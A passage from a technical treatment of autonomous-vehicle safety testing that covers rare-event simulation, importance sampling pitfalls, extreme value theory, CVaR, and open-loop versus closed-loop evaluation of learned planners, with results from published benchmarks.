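Keeping the most dangerous scenes is necessary because the first batch will usually contain no violations. Step 4 fits the chosen family to the ideal distribution by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For a miss probability, the fitted value is the weighted share of misses among the kept scenes.

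In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used the method to test two learned highway drivers, one using lidar alone and one using lidar and camera images. Each drove along a simulated 2 km stretch of California interstate among five other vehicles. The simulation varied the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, and 404 parameters of a network that imitated human drivers recorded on that road. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a small fraction of a second. Under the learned distribution, the other vehicles boxed the test car in and those behind it drove 20% faster, which produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

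The gain is smaller once the runs used to learn the distribution are counted. For the lidar driver, the researchers used 500,000 runs to learn it and another 100,000 to estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁵, with a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. Judging by their plain sample of 1.3 million runs, 600,000 plain runs would have given a standard error of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁶. The method is therefore worth using for rarer events, or when a team can use the same distribution for several versions of the software. For the camera driver, the researchers used only 20,000 learning runs.

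### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Multilevel splitting doesn't require a family of distributions. It sets a series of falling levels L₁, L₂, … for the margin, ending at zero, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next:

> P(margin < 0) = P(margin < L₁) · P(margin < L₂ given margin < L₁) · …

If one run in ten passes each stage, six stages reach 10⁻⁶. A stage works as follows:

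1. Simulate the scenes and set the level so that a tenth of them fall below it.
2. Discard the rest and replace them with copies of the scenes below the level.
3. Change each copy at random, in a way that preserves the proportions of real operation, and reject any change that lifts it back above the level.

If the altered copies were independent, 5,400 runs in each of six stages would give a relative error of 10%, for a total of 32,400 runs instead of 10⁸. Real copies resemble their originals, so reaching that error takes more runs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* notes that splitting handles scenes with many parameters better than the cross-entropy method does.

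*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) tested OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, in ten-second highway scenes with varying traffic and weather. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 s, which happened in about one run in 10,000, or once per 1,250 miles. Compared with the same number of plain runs, splitting cut the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten. Sampling from a distribution learned from the failures that splitting found cut the variance by about a factor of 100. For events more common than one in 1,000, plain sampling was better than splitting.

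The failures fell into four groups, combining sun or rain with small or large differences in speed. In one crash, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception system correctly output high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planner used this estimate poorly and accelerated into the car. The researchers point out that testing either component alone would not have revealed this failure.

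*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2024) adapts splitting to errors that build up over time. The method copies a run up to the moment it first falls below the level, then simulates the rest with new perception errors. For a motorway lane change, the paper reports better estimates with fewer simulations than plain or importance sampling. The method's estimate also converges on the true value as the number of runs grows, which a learned sampling distribution doesn't guarantee.

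### Hostile traffic and a commercial truck

Making the other vehicles dangerous at a few well-chosen moments shortens driving tests the most. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found that such sparse changes greatly reduce the number of test miles without biasing the estimate. Learning when to make these changes is difficult because most moments of a drive contain no information about crashes. A standard reinforcement learning program trained on all of them made no progress.

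In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues solved this problem by discarding the uncritical moments, which made up 99.3% of all time steps in one experiment. On a simulated two-lane highway, the test car then crashed in 0.3% of 400 m drives, compared with 0.000016% in normal traffic. Once weighted to reflect normal traffic, 91,000 of these drives gave the same precision as 190 million ordinary ones, about 2,100 times as many. At a simulated German roundabout, 3,760 tests replaced 8.9 million.

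These figures include the tests but not the simulations used to train the traffic. The researchers can reuse that traffic without retraining it, and doing so made testing a second driving model about 1,000 times faster. They also checked the highway estimate against 234 million plain drives. At the rate they measured, those drives contain only about 37 crashes, so the check confirms the crash rate to within about a third.

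More recently, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated another vehicle cutting in ahead of a truck, while random noise distorted that vehicle's perceived position. Plain sampling found no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. Adaptive stress testing, which searches for likely failures, caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but the collisions were all much alike. A diffusion model, a type of generative network, was trained on increasingly dangerous noise and caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and more probable. In five of the nine, the truck could still have braked in time, so the researchers attributed those collisions to the planner.

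Neither percentage is a failure probability. Despite its title, the paper doesn't weight the collisions to estimate how often they would occur. The plain runs had no collisions, which shows only that the collision probability under this noise is below 0.15% at 95% confidence. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) estimates probabilities by combining levels with a mixture of sampling distributions. It reports accurate results for probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵, but its numerical examples come from reliability engineering, not driving.

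### When a small standard error misleads

Importance sampling can produce an estimate that looks precise but is far too low. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives an extreme example, in which a simulated car follows another at 70 km/h, 15 m behind, and has to brake when the other car stops. In each of 100 time steps, a perception error model trained on the results of a real image detector determines whether the car detects the vehicle ahead. A run counts as a crash if the distance between the cars falls below 2 m.

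| Sampling distribution | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain sampling | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| every frame missed with probability 0.5 | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| every frame missed with probability 0.5 | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| learned, depending on distance | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With 100 runs, the 50% rule produced the most crashes and a standard error of only 18% of its estimate. But this estimate is 33 orders of magnitude lower than the one from the learned distribution, which took another 1,000 runs to learn. The true value is unknown. The estimate from the learned distribution has a standard error of 76%, but runs with three different safety scores gave estimates within a factor of about three of each other.

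Suppose a run of the braking car has 100 frames, three of them critical, and the tester raises the miss probability to 0.5 in every frame. A typical run then misses about 48 of the 97 harmless frames, and each needless miss multiplies the run's weight by 0.04. The estimate from 1,000 runs would almost certainly be below 10⁻²⁰, although the true value is 8 × 10⁻⁶. Over endless repetitions, the estimates would still average to the true value, because a run with very few needless misses has an enormous weight, but no tester would ever see such a run. The learned distribution avoids this problem by lowering the detection rate only at distances where a miss matters. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* also lets the sampling distribution depend on the current state, because earlier methods did not scale to long runs.

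Testers can catch this mistake by averaging the weights of all runs, including the harmless ones. The average should be close to 1, but for the 50% rule it would be nearly zero.

This check doesn't reveal a type of failure that the sampling distribution rarely produces. Suppose glare causes a violation with probability 10⁻⁶ and spray causes one with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, for a total of 10⁻⁵. The tester knows only about glare, so half of the 1,000 runs are drawn from glare violations and half from normal operation. In more than 99% of such tests, no spray violation appears. The estimate is 10⁻⁶, ten times too low, with a standard error of 3%, and the weights average 1 as they should. In the remaining tests, a single spray violation makes the estimate about 200 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates how often language models produce harmful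 output, calls this problem under-coverage.

O'Kelly and colleagues' cross-entropy estimates may be too low because the method overlooked some failures. For the camera driver and a threshold of 0.24 s, they estimated a probability of 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ with the cross-entropy method and 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ with the same number of plain runs. The difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it could be chance, but the cross-entropy estimate was also lower at the other three thresholds. They count the method's smaller standard error as an advantage, though overlooking some failures would also reduce it. Feng and colleagues found a similar fault when they let the hostile traffic generate its own training data. The crash rate estimated with that traffic was too low.

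A guaranteed upper limit would be safer than a standard error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance sampling estimator with guarantees for a finite number of runs. Such guarantees can be very loose, though. In the glare example no weight is above 2, and Hoeffding's inequality would give an upper limit of about 8% after 1,000 runs, which is far too high to be useful for a probability of 10⁻⁵. A more practical check is to compare the method with plain sampling at a milder threshold, where plain sampling needs few enough runs to be feasible. If the two disagree there, the estimate at the real limit should not be trusted.

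### What the estimate takes from its model

Even a perfect calculation only gives the probability of a violation in the simulated world, and a wrong miss rate there can change that probability enormously. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that misses 1% of images and has to miss 20 in a row to cause a crash. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is 10⁻⁴⁰. If the detector misses 2% of images instead, the probability is a million times higher.

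It is hard to apply the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to a real car. The error model was trained on about 37,500 labelled objects, and it treats misses in successive frames as independent given the other car's distance, position and visibility. It doesn't include weather or time of day, which Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge as a limitation. If dirt on the lens hid the other car throughout one approach in a million, the true probability would be 200 million times the estimate.

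Leaving a sensor out of the simulator can make the estimate too high. Norden and colleagues used a simulator without radar, which most cars with OpenPilot have, so they note that real cars might avoid some of the crashes found in simulation.

Developers can test parts of a simulator against reality. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a traffic model that produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre at a roundabout, against a real rate of 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. It also reproduced the types and severity of the crashes in police reports. This is good evidence about how human drivers behave at that roundabout, but not about whether a simulated camera fails when a real one would.

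Warner and colleagues simulate the largest noise that a sensor's specification allows, so they don't have to measure its actual noise. They argue that a better sensor should be at least as safe, but this argument doesn't cover lasting bias. Their simulated noise is equally likely to make a reading too long or too short, so if time steps are independent, ten overestimates in a row have a probability of 1 in 1,024. A sensor that always reads 1 m too long produces ten in a row every time, and its error could still be within the specification.

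### Extrapolating from recorded errors

Extreme value theory needs no simulator. It estimates the probability of errors larger than any on record from the largest ones that are. Testers choose a high threshold u and look only at the *excesses*, the amounts by which errors exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

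> P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) if ξ = 0

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible error, and if ξ is positive, very large errors remain fairly likely. Testers calculate the violation probability by multiplying the share of cases above the threshold by the probability that an error above the threshold reaches the limit.

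Suppose 1% of recorded clips have an overestimate above 1.5 m, and the scale is 0.4 m. The braking car's limit of 3.75 m is 2.25 m above that threshold.

| Shape ξ | Largest possible error | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.5 m | 0 |
| 0 | none | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | none | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.3 | none | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The earlier target for this car was one violation in 20,000 approaches, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. The car meets that target if the shape parameter is below about 0.02 and fails if the parameter is higher.

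An ordinary test set is too small to determine the shape that precisely. The standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of excesses. Ten thousand clips provide 100 excesses, so an estimate of 0 has a standard error of 0.1 and a 95% range of about −0.2 to 0.2. Across that range, the violation probability varies from zero to 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, even if the scale is known exactly. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 10,000 excesses, or a million clips. At the target rate, a million clips would contain about 50 violations, which the team could count directly.

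If the threshold is too low, the fit depends on ordinary errors, to which the theory doesn't apply, but raising it too far leaves few excesses to fit. Testers usually fit the distribution at several thresholds and look for a range in which the estimated shape stays about the same. They should use only the largest error from each clip, because errors in neighbouring frames are not independent. Where the allowed deviation changes with the situation, they can fit the ratio of error to allowed deviation and extrapolate to a ratio of 1.

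A more basic problem is that a neural network may have a way of failing that is unrelated to its smaller errors. Errors of 1 or 2 m might come from slightly misplaced boxes, while a 10 m error arises when the network confuses the stopped vehicle with one behind it. If this confusion affects one clip in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 clips contain no example. A perfect fit to the other errors, with a shape parameter of 0, then gives a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁵, but the true probability is almost four times as high. Missed objects, such as the pedestrians that SMIRK's detector overlooked, pose a similar problem because they have no measured error to include in the fit.

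Extrapolation is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If every plausible tail shape gives a violation probability above the target, the component needs work even though no recorded clip broke the limit. A result below the target holds only if large errors have the same causes as the smaller errors used in the fit.

### The mean of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. It is the mean error in the worst fraction α of cases. On a test set of n cases, testers average the αn largest errors. The general formula is

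> CVaR = minimum over t of { t + E[max(error − t, 0)] / α }

where the best t is the value that a fraction α of errors exceed. In this form, developers can also use CVaR as a training objective and adjust t together with the network's weights, so that training concentrates on the worst cases.

Detector B has 20 errors of 10 m among 10,000 frames. The mean of its worst 1% of errors is 2.16 m, compared with 0.5 m for the steadier detector A, and the mean of its worst 0.1% is 10 m. CVaR at 1% therefore ranks the two detectors correctly, unlike the mean and the 99th percentile. It is also less sensitive than the maximum to a single wrong label. One false error of 10 m among 10,000 correct small ones raises the mean of the worst 1% by only about 0.1 m.

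CVaR at 1% is easy to estimate because it depends little on the very largest errors, but those are the errors that break the limit. In the extrapolation example, as the shape goes from −0.2 to 0.3, the mean of the worst 1% rises only from 1.83 m to 2.07 m, while the violation probability rises from zero to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. Detector B would even pass a requirement that the mean of its worst 1% stay within 3.75 m.

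If the CVaR is within the limit, at most a fraction α of the test cases violate the limit. For a target of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the team therefore has to set α to 5 × 10⁻⁵. With 20,000 test cases, the worst fraction is then a single case, so CVaR equals the maximum error. At α = 1%, CVaR is a good measure for comparing software versions or training a detector, provided that the team assigns a finite error to missed objects, since otherwise one miss makes the result infinite.

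## Testing a learned planner

Every method so far needs an error for each test case, but a planner outputs a path, and in most traffic several paths are correct. One driver may pass a cone 1.5 m to its left and another 1.5 m to its right, and the average of their paths runs over the cone.

A recording contains only the path that one human driver took, so scoring a planner by its distance from that path can be misleading. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from nuPlan, a simulator that draws on 1,300 hours of real driving. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the car-following formula from earlier tests, stays on the road throughout but scores badly because it chooses a different lane from the human driver. A small neural network predicts the human's lane and scores well, but when it controls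 the car, its errors build up until the car leaves the road.

Distance from the recorded path also does not account for obstacles. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that merging left and merging right can have the same error, even if one hits a car in the next lane.

### Three references for a path

The recorded path is the easiest reference to use. Testers usually calculate the average displacement error, which is the mean distance between planned and recorded positions, or the final displacement error, which is the distance at the end of the path. Neither needs a simulator or a judgement about safety. But the recording covers only the positions the human driver reached, so it can't show how a car that has drifted half a metre off that path should recover.

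A trusted planner can provide a reference path from any position. It can be too slow for a real car, or use the true positions of all objects, which only a simulator can provide. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner by Dauner and colleagues, generates 15 candidate paths from five target speeds and three sideways positions, simulates each for four seconds, and picks the one with the best score for traffic rules, progress and comfort. A tester can score the learned planner's path in the same way and limit how far its score may fall below the best candidate's. Passing the cone on the other side then isn't penalised if both sides are equally good. However, a trusted planner can miss dangers. PDM-Closed simulates other road users at their current velocity, so it wouldn't penalise a path that is dangerous only if someone brakes.

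The third reference is a safe set, which contains all the positions acceptable at a given moment. The error is zero inside the set, and outside it the error is the distance to the nearest safe position. This reference suits a worst-case limit best because every safe path has zero error.

Rules can define the safe set. The best-known example is responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), the safe-distance formulas introduced earlier. *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes RSS as a formal model for deciding whether a planner's output would cause a collision for which the car is responsible. A rule for following distance needs only the braking calculation. Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s and the one in front can brake at up to 8 m/s². The front car could stop within 14.1 m, while the car behind needs 26.25 m to react and stop.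 Any position less than 12.2 m behind the front car is therefore outside the safe set.

Alternatively, the set can exclude every position that another road user could reach. A pedestrian who can move at 2 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 6 m after three seconds. If someone stands 2 m from the car's path, the car has one second to stop before that person could be in front of it, which limits it to 3 m/s, or about 11 km/h. Few cities would accept cars that slow to that speed beside every pedestrian. Zhou and colleagues also object that such strict constraints can be needlessly conservative, even in ordinary car-following. Someone therefore has to decide which movements of other people the planner may rule out, and the quality of the safe set depends on that decision.

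### Small errors that last

A car 1.9 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.8 m of room on each side. If it points 1° away from the lane's direction at 15 m/s, it drifts sideways by 0.26 m each second. After three seconds it has drifted 0.79 m and is about to cross the line.

The table compares this with two other errors over the same three seconds, at ten frames a second.

| Heading error | Mean size | Root mean square | Largest sideways offset |
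|---|---|---|---|
| 1° to the left in every frame | 1° | 1° | 0.79 m |
| 1°, alternating left and right | 1° | 1° | 0.03 m |
| 10° to the left in one frame, then none | 0.33° | 1.8° | 0.26 m |

The steady and alternating errors have the same averages, but only the steady error takes the car to the edge of its lane. The single 10° error has the highest root mean square, yet it takes the car only a third of the way to the edge.

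Whether the steady error takes the car out of the lane depends on how the planner responds to drift. Suppose a planner has a constant bias of 1° to the left but turns the car back by 5° for every metre it is off centre. The drift stops at 0.2 m, where the correction cancels the bias. A planner with the same bias and no correction leaves the lane, even though both make the same error on images recorded from the middle of the lane.

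### Why errors can grow with the square of time

A planner that has drifted receives camera images that its training data may not contain, so it may make further mistakes. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how much damage this can do. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it. Let ε be the average probability that the learned planner chooses a different action from the expert in situations that the *expert* encounters. (This ε is a probability, whereas ε(x) is an allowed deviation.) Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost over T steps. Then

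> J(learned) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Along the expert's path, the expected number of disagreements is Tε, so the probability of at least one is at most Tε. After the first disagreement, the planner may reach unfamiliar states, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, for a total cost of up to T. Multiplying this cost by the probability bound gives T²ε.

With ten decisions a second and a disagreement in one decision per 1,000, the bound allows up to 10 extra bad steps in a ten-second drive and 40 in a twenty-second drive. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the figures would be 0.1 and 0.2. For a 100-second drive, the bound is 1,000 bad steps out of 1,000, which no planner could exceed.

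This is a worst case, and the proof assumes nothing about the planner's ability to recover. Ross and colleagues note that some problems show quadratic growth, but driving need not be one of them. They also give a better bound, uTε, which applies if ε is measured in the situations the *learned* planner gets into. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. With u = 5, the extra cost in the ten-second drive is at most 0.5. A drift of 20 cm has a small u because an expert can steer back, but u can be as large as T for pulling out in front of a truck.

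The theorem counts an action as either the same as the expert's or different, but two planned paths almost always differ by a few centimetres. If testers count small differences as agreement, the quadratic bound no longer holds, because a small difference repeated for three seconds also takes the car away from the situations the expert encountered.

Ross and colleagues developed a training method, DAgger, from the better bound. The learned planner drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation the planner reaches, and the planner trains on all the data collected so far. Testers can adapt this procedure by comparing the learned planner with a trusted one in situations the learned planner has caused.

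### What open-loop scores predict

In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for each recorded moment, but the recording continues unchanged whatever path it proposes. In a closed-loop test, the car follows the path, and the planner must plan again from the resulting situation. Open-loop tests need far fewer resources, so researchers have tried for years to find out how well their results predict closed-loop driving.

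For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer in the CARLA simulator while an automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes. In the half of the networks with the lowest squared steering error, the correlation between that error and success rate had a magnitude of only 0.39. Of two networks with similar errors, one crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and the other completed most of its trips.

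The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues also tested the networks on images from cameras facing 30° to the left and right. These images resemble what a car sees after it has strayed, so they test recovery. The researchers also tried adding up errors over time, because a lasting bias to one side leads to a crash. To their surprise, this didn't help, probably because the errors were still measured on the expert's drive, so their sum couldn't distinguish a planner that corrects its drift from one that doesn't.

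Five years later, Dauner and colleagues found that the two kinds of score can conflict. All scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Match with human path | Driving in replayed traffic | Driving in reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Open, a small network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| the human path itself | 100 | 94 | 80 |

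PDM-Open matches the human path best of all the planners, although it receives no information about other vehicles. PDM-Hybrid follows PDM-Closed for the first two seconds of the path and uses a network to correct the rest. The correction doubled the open-loop score but did not change how the car drove, because the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds.

The advantage of rule-based planners may be partly an artefact of the nuPlan benchmark. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) notes that the benchmark's reacting vehicles use a model similar to IDM, which may favour an IDM planner. PDM-Closed also scores paths in much the same way as the benchmark, and nuPlan gives every planner the true positions of all objects.

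More recent studies confirm that simple path errors are poor predictors of driving performance. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of a driving network on longer routes in CARLA and compared open-loop measures with the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and other infractions. Codevilla's two best steering measures had correlations with the driving score of only 0.22 and 0.56. A new measure, which gives more weight to errors where the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. But it may be a poor guide to the worst cases, since it gives little weight to errors the network makes confidently.

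*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results from two current benchmarks, NAVSIM (open-loop) and Bench2Drive (closed-loop). NAVSIM scores a planned four-second path on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Its overall score ranked eight planners in nearly the same order as Bench2Drive did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. For plain path error, the correlation across seven planners was −0.36. With so few planners, even a correlation of −0.7 would not have been statistically significant, so this result alone doesn't show that path error is useless.

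The 0.90 correlation is encouraging, but the correlation was only 0.45 for the collision part of the NAVSIM score, compared with 0.83 for progress along the route. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, although they also say that the protocol behind these results reports slow driving separately. A simpler explanation for the weak correlation is that all eight collision scores lay between 97.8 and 99.5, so they barely distinguish the planners. Because the driving score is an average, predicting it well is no evidence about the worst run.

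Open-loop tests can still identify bad planners. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the network with the largest path error also drove worst, although the one with the smallest error didn't drive best. Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo study in which open-loop loss predicted closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not between families. A team comparing two versions of its own planner can therefore learn more from open-loop scores than someone comparing rival products. Overall, these scores seem useful for fast iteration but weak as final evidence, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes.

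### Hazards edited into real scenes

Recorded drives contain few serious hazards, so *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added them to nuScenes images. It combined 850 scenes with 21 kinds of hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction or a collapsed road surface. An AI model that reads images and text selected 3,446 suitable combinations, and an image editor inserted the hazards. After an automated review, 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes remained. People checked 168 of these and accepted 163.

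The human driver's path may run straight through the new hazard, so it no longer works as a reference. Luo and colleagues instead mark a hazard region on the ground and measure the smallest distance d between that region and the area the car would sweep. Each scene then gets a clearance score:

> 0 if the car enters the region, otherwise the smaller of d / d_safe and 1

where d_safe is the required clearance. The mean of these scores is the benchmark's main result, called hazard clearance compliance. In the table, the column for scenes in which the car stayed out follows from the two before it.

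| Planner | Entered the region | Mean clearance score | Mean score when it stayed out | Mean change of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.11% | 21.03% | 96% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92% | 19.64% | 93% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.51% | 18.66% | 91% | 1.68 m |
| VAD | 80.26% | 13.89% | 70% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.93% | 10.37% | 57% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.36% | 9.52% | 57% | 1.40 m |
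| DrivoR | 92.13% | 4.86% | 62% | 1.25 m |

By the formula, the best result, ST-P3's 21.03%, is an average of partial scores, although the paper's table captions describe it as the share of scenes handled safely. For ST-P3 the difference is small, because it usually kept nearly the full clearance when it avoided the region. OmniDrive stayed out of the region in about 17% of scenes, but often by a small margin. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most but wasn't the safest, so a larger change in response to a hazard isn't necessarily safer.

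These figures come from a single planned path per scene. A real car would plan again a moment later and might still brake, though the failures in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* persisted despite replanning. The car's speed comes from a driver who had no hazard ahead, and the screening considers road layout, space and occlusion but not stopping distance. The test may therefore include hazards that no planner could stop for, such as a hole that appears 10 m away when the car is travelling at 15 m/s. It would help to know how often the path planned for the original scene crosses the same region. If that figure were 95%, a result of 78% would mean that the planner avoided some hazards, while equal figures would suggest that it ignored them.

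### Unfamiliar scenes in closed loop

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) avoids several of these problems by letting the planners drive. The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, with an average length of 219 m. One route in each pair contains a standard situation, and the other has the same road and traffic but one unfamiliar element, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. The benchmark covers 17 kinds of unfamiliar situation. Each planner drove with three random seeds. A run succeeds if the car completes the route without an infraction.

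| Planner | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% |
| rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% |

The headline drop of 22.8% is the mean relative change across the seven learned planners. *BLUE* (2026), which also uses the benchmark, calculates relative change as the difference between the results on familiar and unfamiliar routes, divided by the familiar result. The average drop is 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%. The relative change alone is a poor way to choose a planner, because Orion had the smallest relative drop but still failed on more than half of the unfamiliar routes.

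The expert's results show that nearly all the routes are solvable. The researchers extended the expert specifically to handle these situations, so its results aren't evidence that rules generalise better than learning.

PlanT 2.0 is the most informative case here because it receives the true positions of all objects, so its failures can't come from faulty perception. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, the planner's score fell from 100 to 0, apparently because it had learned to drive round cones. On fully blocked roads, its score fell by 69.5%.

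For the four strongest learned planners, a combined score of driving quality and success fell by 53.6% where the car needed an unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road, but by 7.2% where it had to slow down for something that merely looked different.

Neither benchmark measures real risk, which also depends on how often the hazards occur. The failure rates themselves depend on the choice of scenes. Luo and colleagues' mix of hazards reflects which scenes were suitable for editing, and their 3,181 cases come from only 850 original scenes, so many share a scene. Gerstenecker and colleagues say that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. A planner may not need to handle a wall with a picture of a road on it for that, but one that can't stop when the road ahead is full of trucks has a fault worth repairing, however rarely that happens.

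### A test procedure

A worst-case test of a planner can use the safe set as its reference and apply the limit at every time step t of a closed-loop run:

> distance from the car's state at t to the safe set at t ≤ allowed deviation

In the lane example, the safe set could be the centre line, with an allowed deviation of 0.8 m. If the simulator leaves out steering errors of up to 0.2 m and positioning errors of up to 0.1 m, the limit falls to 0.5 m. A steady heading error of 1° exceeds that limit after 1.9 s.

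The safe set must also account for heading and speed. A car that is 0.4 m off centre and points 3° outwards is still within its lane, but if it brakes in a straight line from 15 m/s, it moves another 1.4 m off centre before it stops. Testers can include only states from which an emergency manoeuvre would still end safely.

The test then has five steps:

1. Run the planner open-loop on recorded scenes, including starting positions shifted sideways and turned slightly, and reject versions that already leave the safe set.
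2. Run it in closed loop with the true object list.
3. Repeat the same runs with perception errors that stay within their allowed deviation.
4. Repeat them with errors recorded from the real detector, or with imitations from a model such as EMPERROR.
5. For each run, record the largest ratio of deviation to limit over all time steps, and apply the pass criterion to these ratios.

The perception errors should include constant biases and long gaps in detection, because a planner that smooths out random noise may still follow a biased lane estimate out of its lane.

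Steps 2 to 4 help locate the fault. If the car leaves the safe set even with the true object list, the fault is in the planner. If it leaves only when errors within the allowed deviation are added, that limit is too loose for this planner. If only the detector's larger errors cause it to leave, the detector needs improvement. For every violation, the team should also repeat the run with the trusted planner, because a collision that no planner could have avoided belongs in the discussion of the operational design domain.

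*NuPlan* (2021) points out that in simulation, replayed vehicles can drive into the planner's car when it isn't where the human driver was, which produces false collisions. Simulated vehicles that react can hide the planner's real mistakes by braking when it cuts in. Testing with both kinds of traffic and examining the cases where the results differ is more reliable than using only one.

### When one network does everything

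Many of the planners in these benchmarks are single networks that turn camera images into a path. They don't take an object list as input, so testers can't feed them a 3 m overestimate of distance. Testers have to alter the images instead, for example by adding glare or hiding a vehicle for three frames, without knowing how large an error this causes inside the network. Steps 3 and 4 therefore show that a disturbance is dangerous but not which error limit it exceeded.

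Some of these networks also output the objects they detect, but the planned path may not depend on that output. In *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. When cars were parked at odd angles, it got their orientation wrong but sometimes avoided them anyway. Detection results, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the path.

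The limit on the car's distance from the safe set still works, because it uses true positions from the simulator and doesn't depend on the network's internals. But the safety argument then relies on this limit alone, and retraining the network makes all earlier runs out of date.

Closed-loop runs also require new images, because the recorded ones no longer match the car's view once it leaves the recorded path. The earlier control for generated images applies here too: if the network's planned paths for a recorded scene and its regenerated copy differ by up to 0.2 m, that amount must be subtracted from the limit. In the lane example, this reduces the limit from 0.5 m to 0.3 m.

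## Proving a limit for every input in a region

Testing checks only individual inputs, so a detector that estimates the distance correctly at 30 m and at 31 m may still be wrong at 30.4 m. A finer grid only makes the gaps smaller. Proving a requirement for a continuous set of inputs involves calculating limits on the network's output that hold for every input in the set, then comparing those limits with the requirement.

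Many proofs about neural networks concern only *robustness*, which means that the output stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly. A robust network can still be inaccurate. For example, one that reports 31 m for every image is perfectly robust, but its output is usually wrong. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) aimed to prove correctness instead, meaning that the output is within a stated tolerance of the true value for every input of interest.

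### Cutting the state space into tiles

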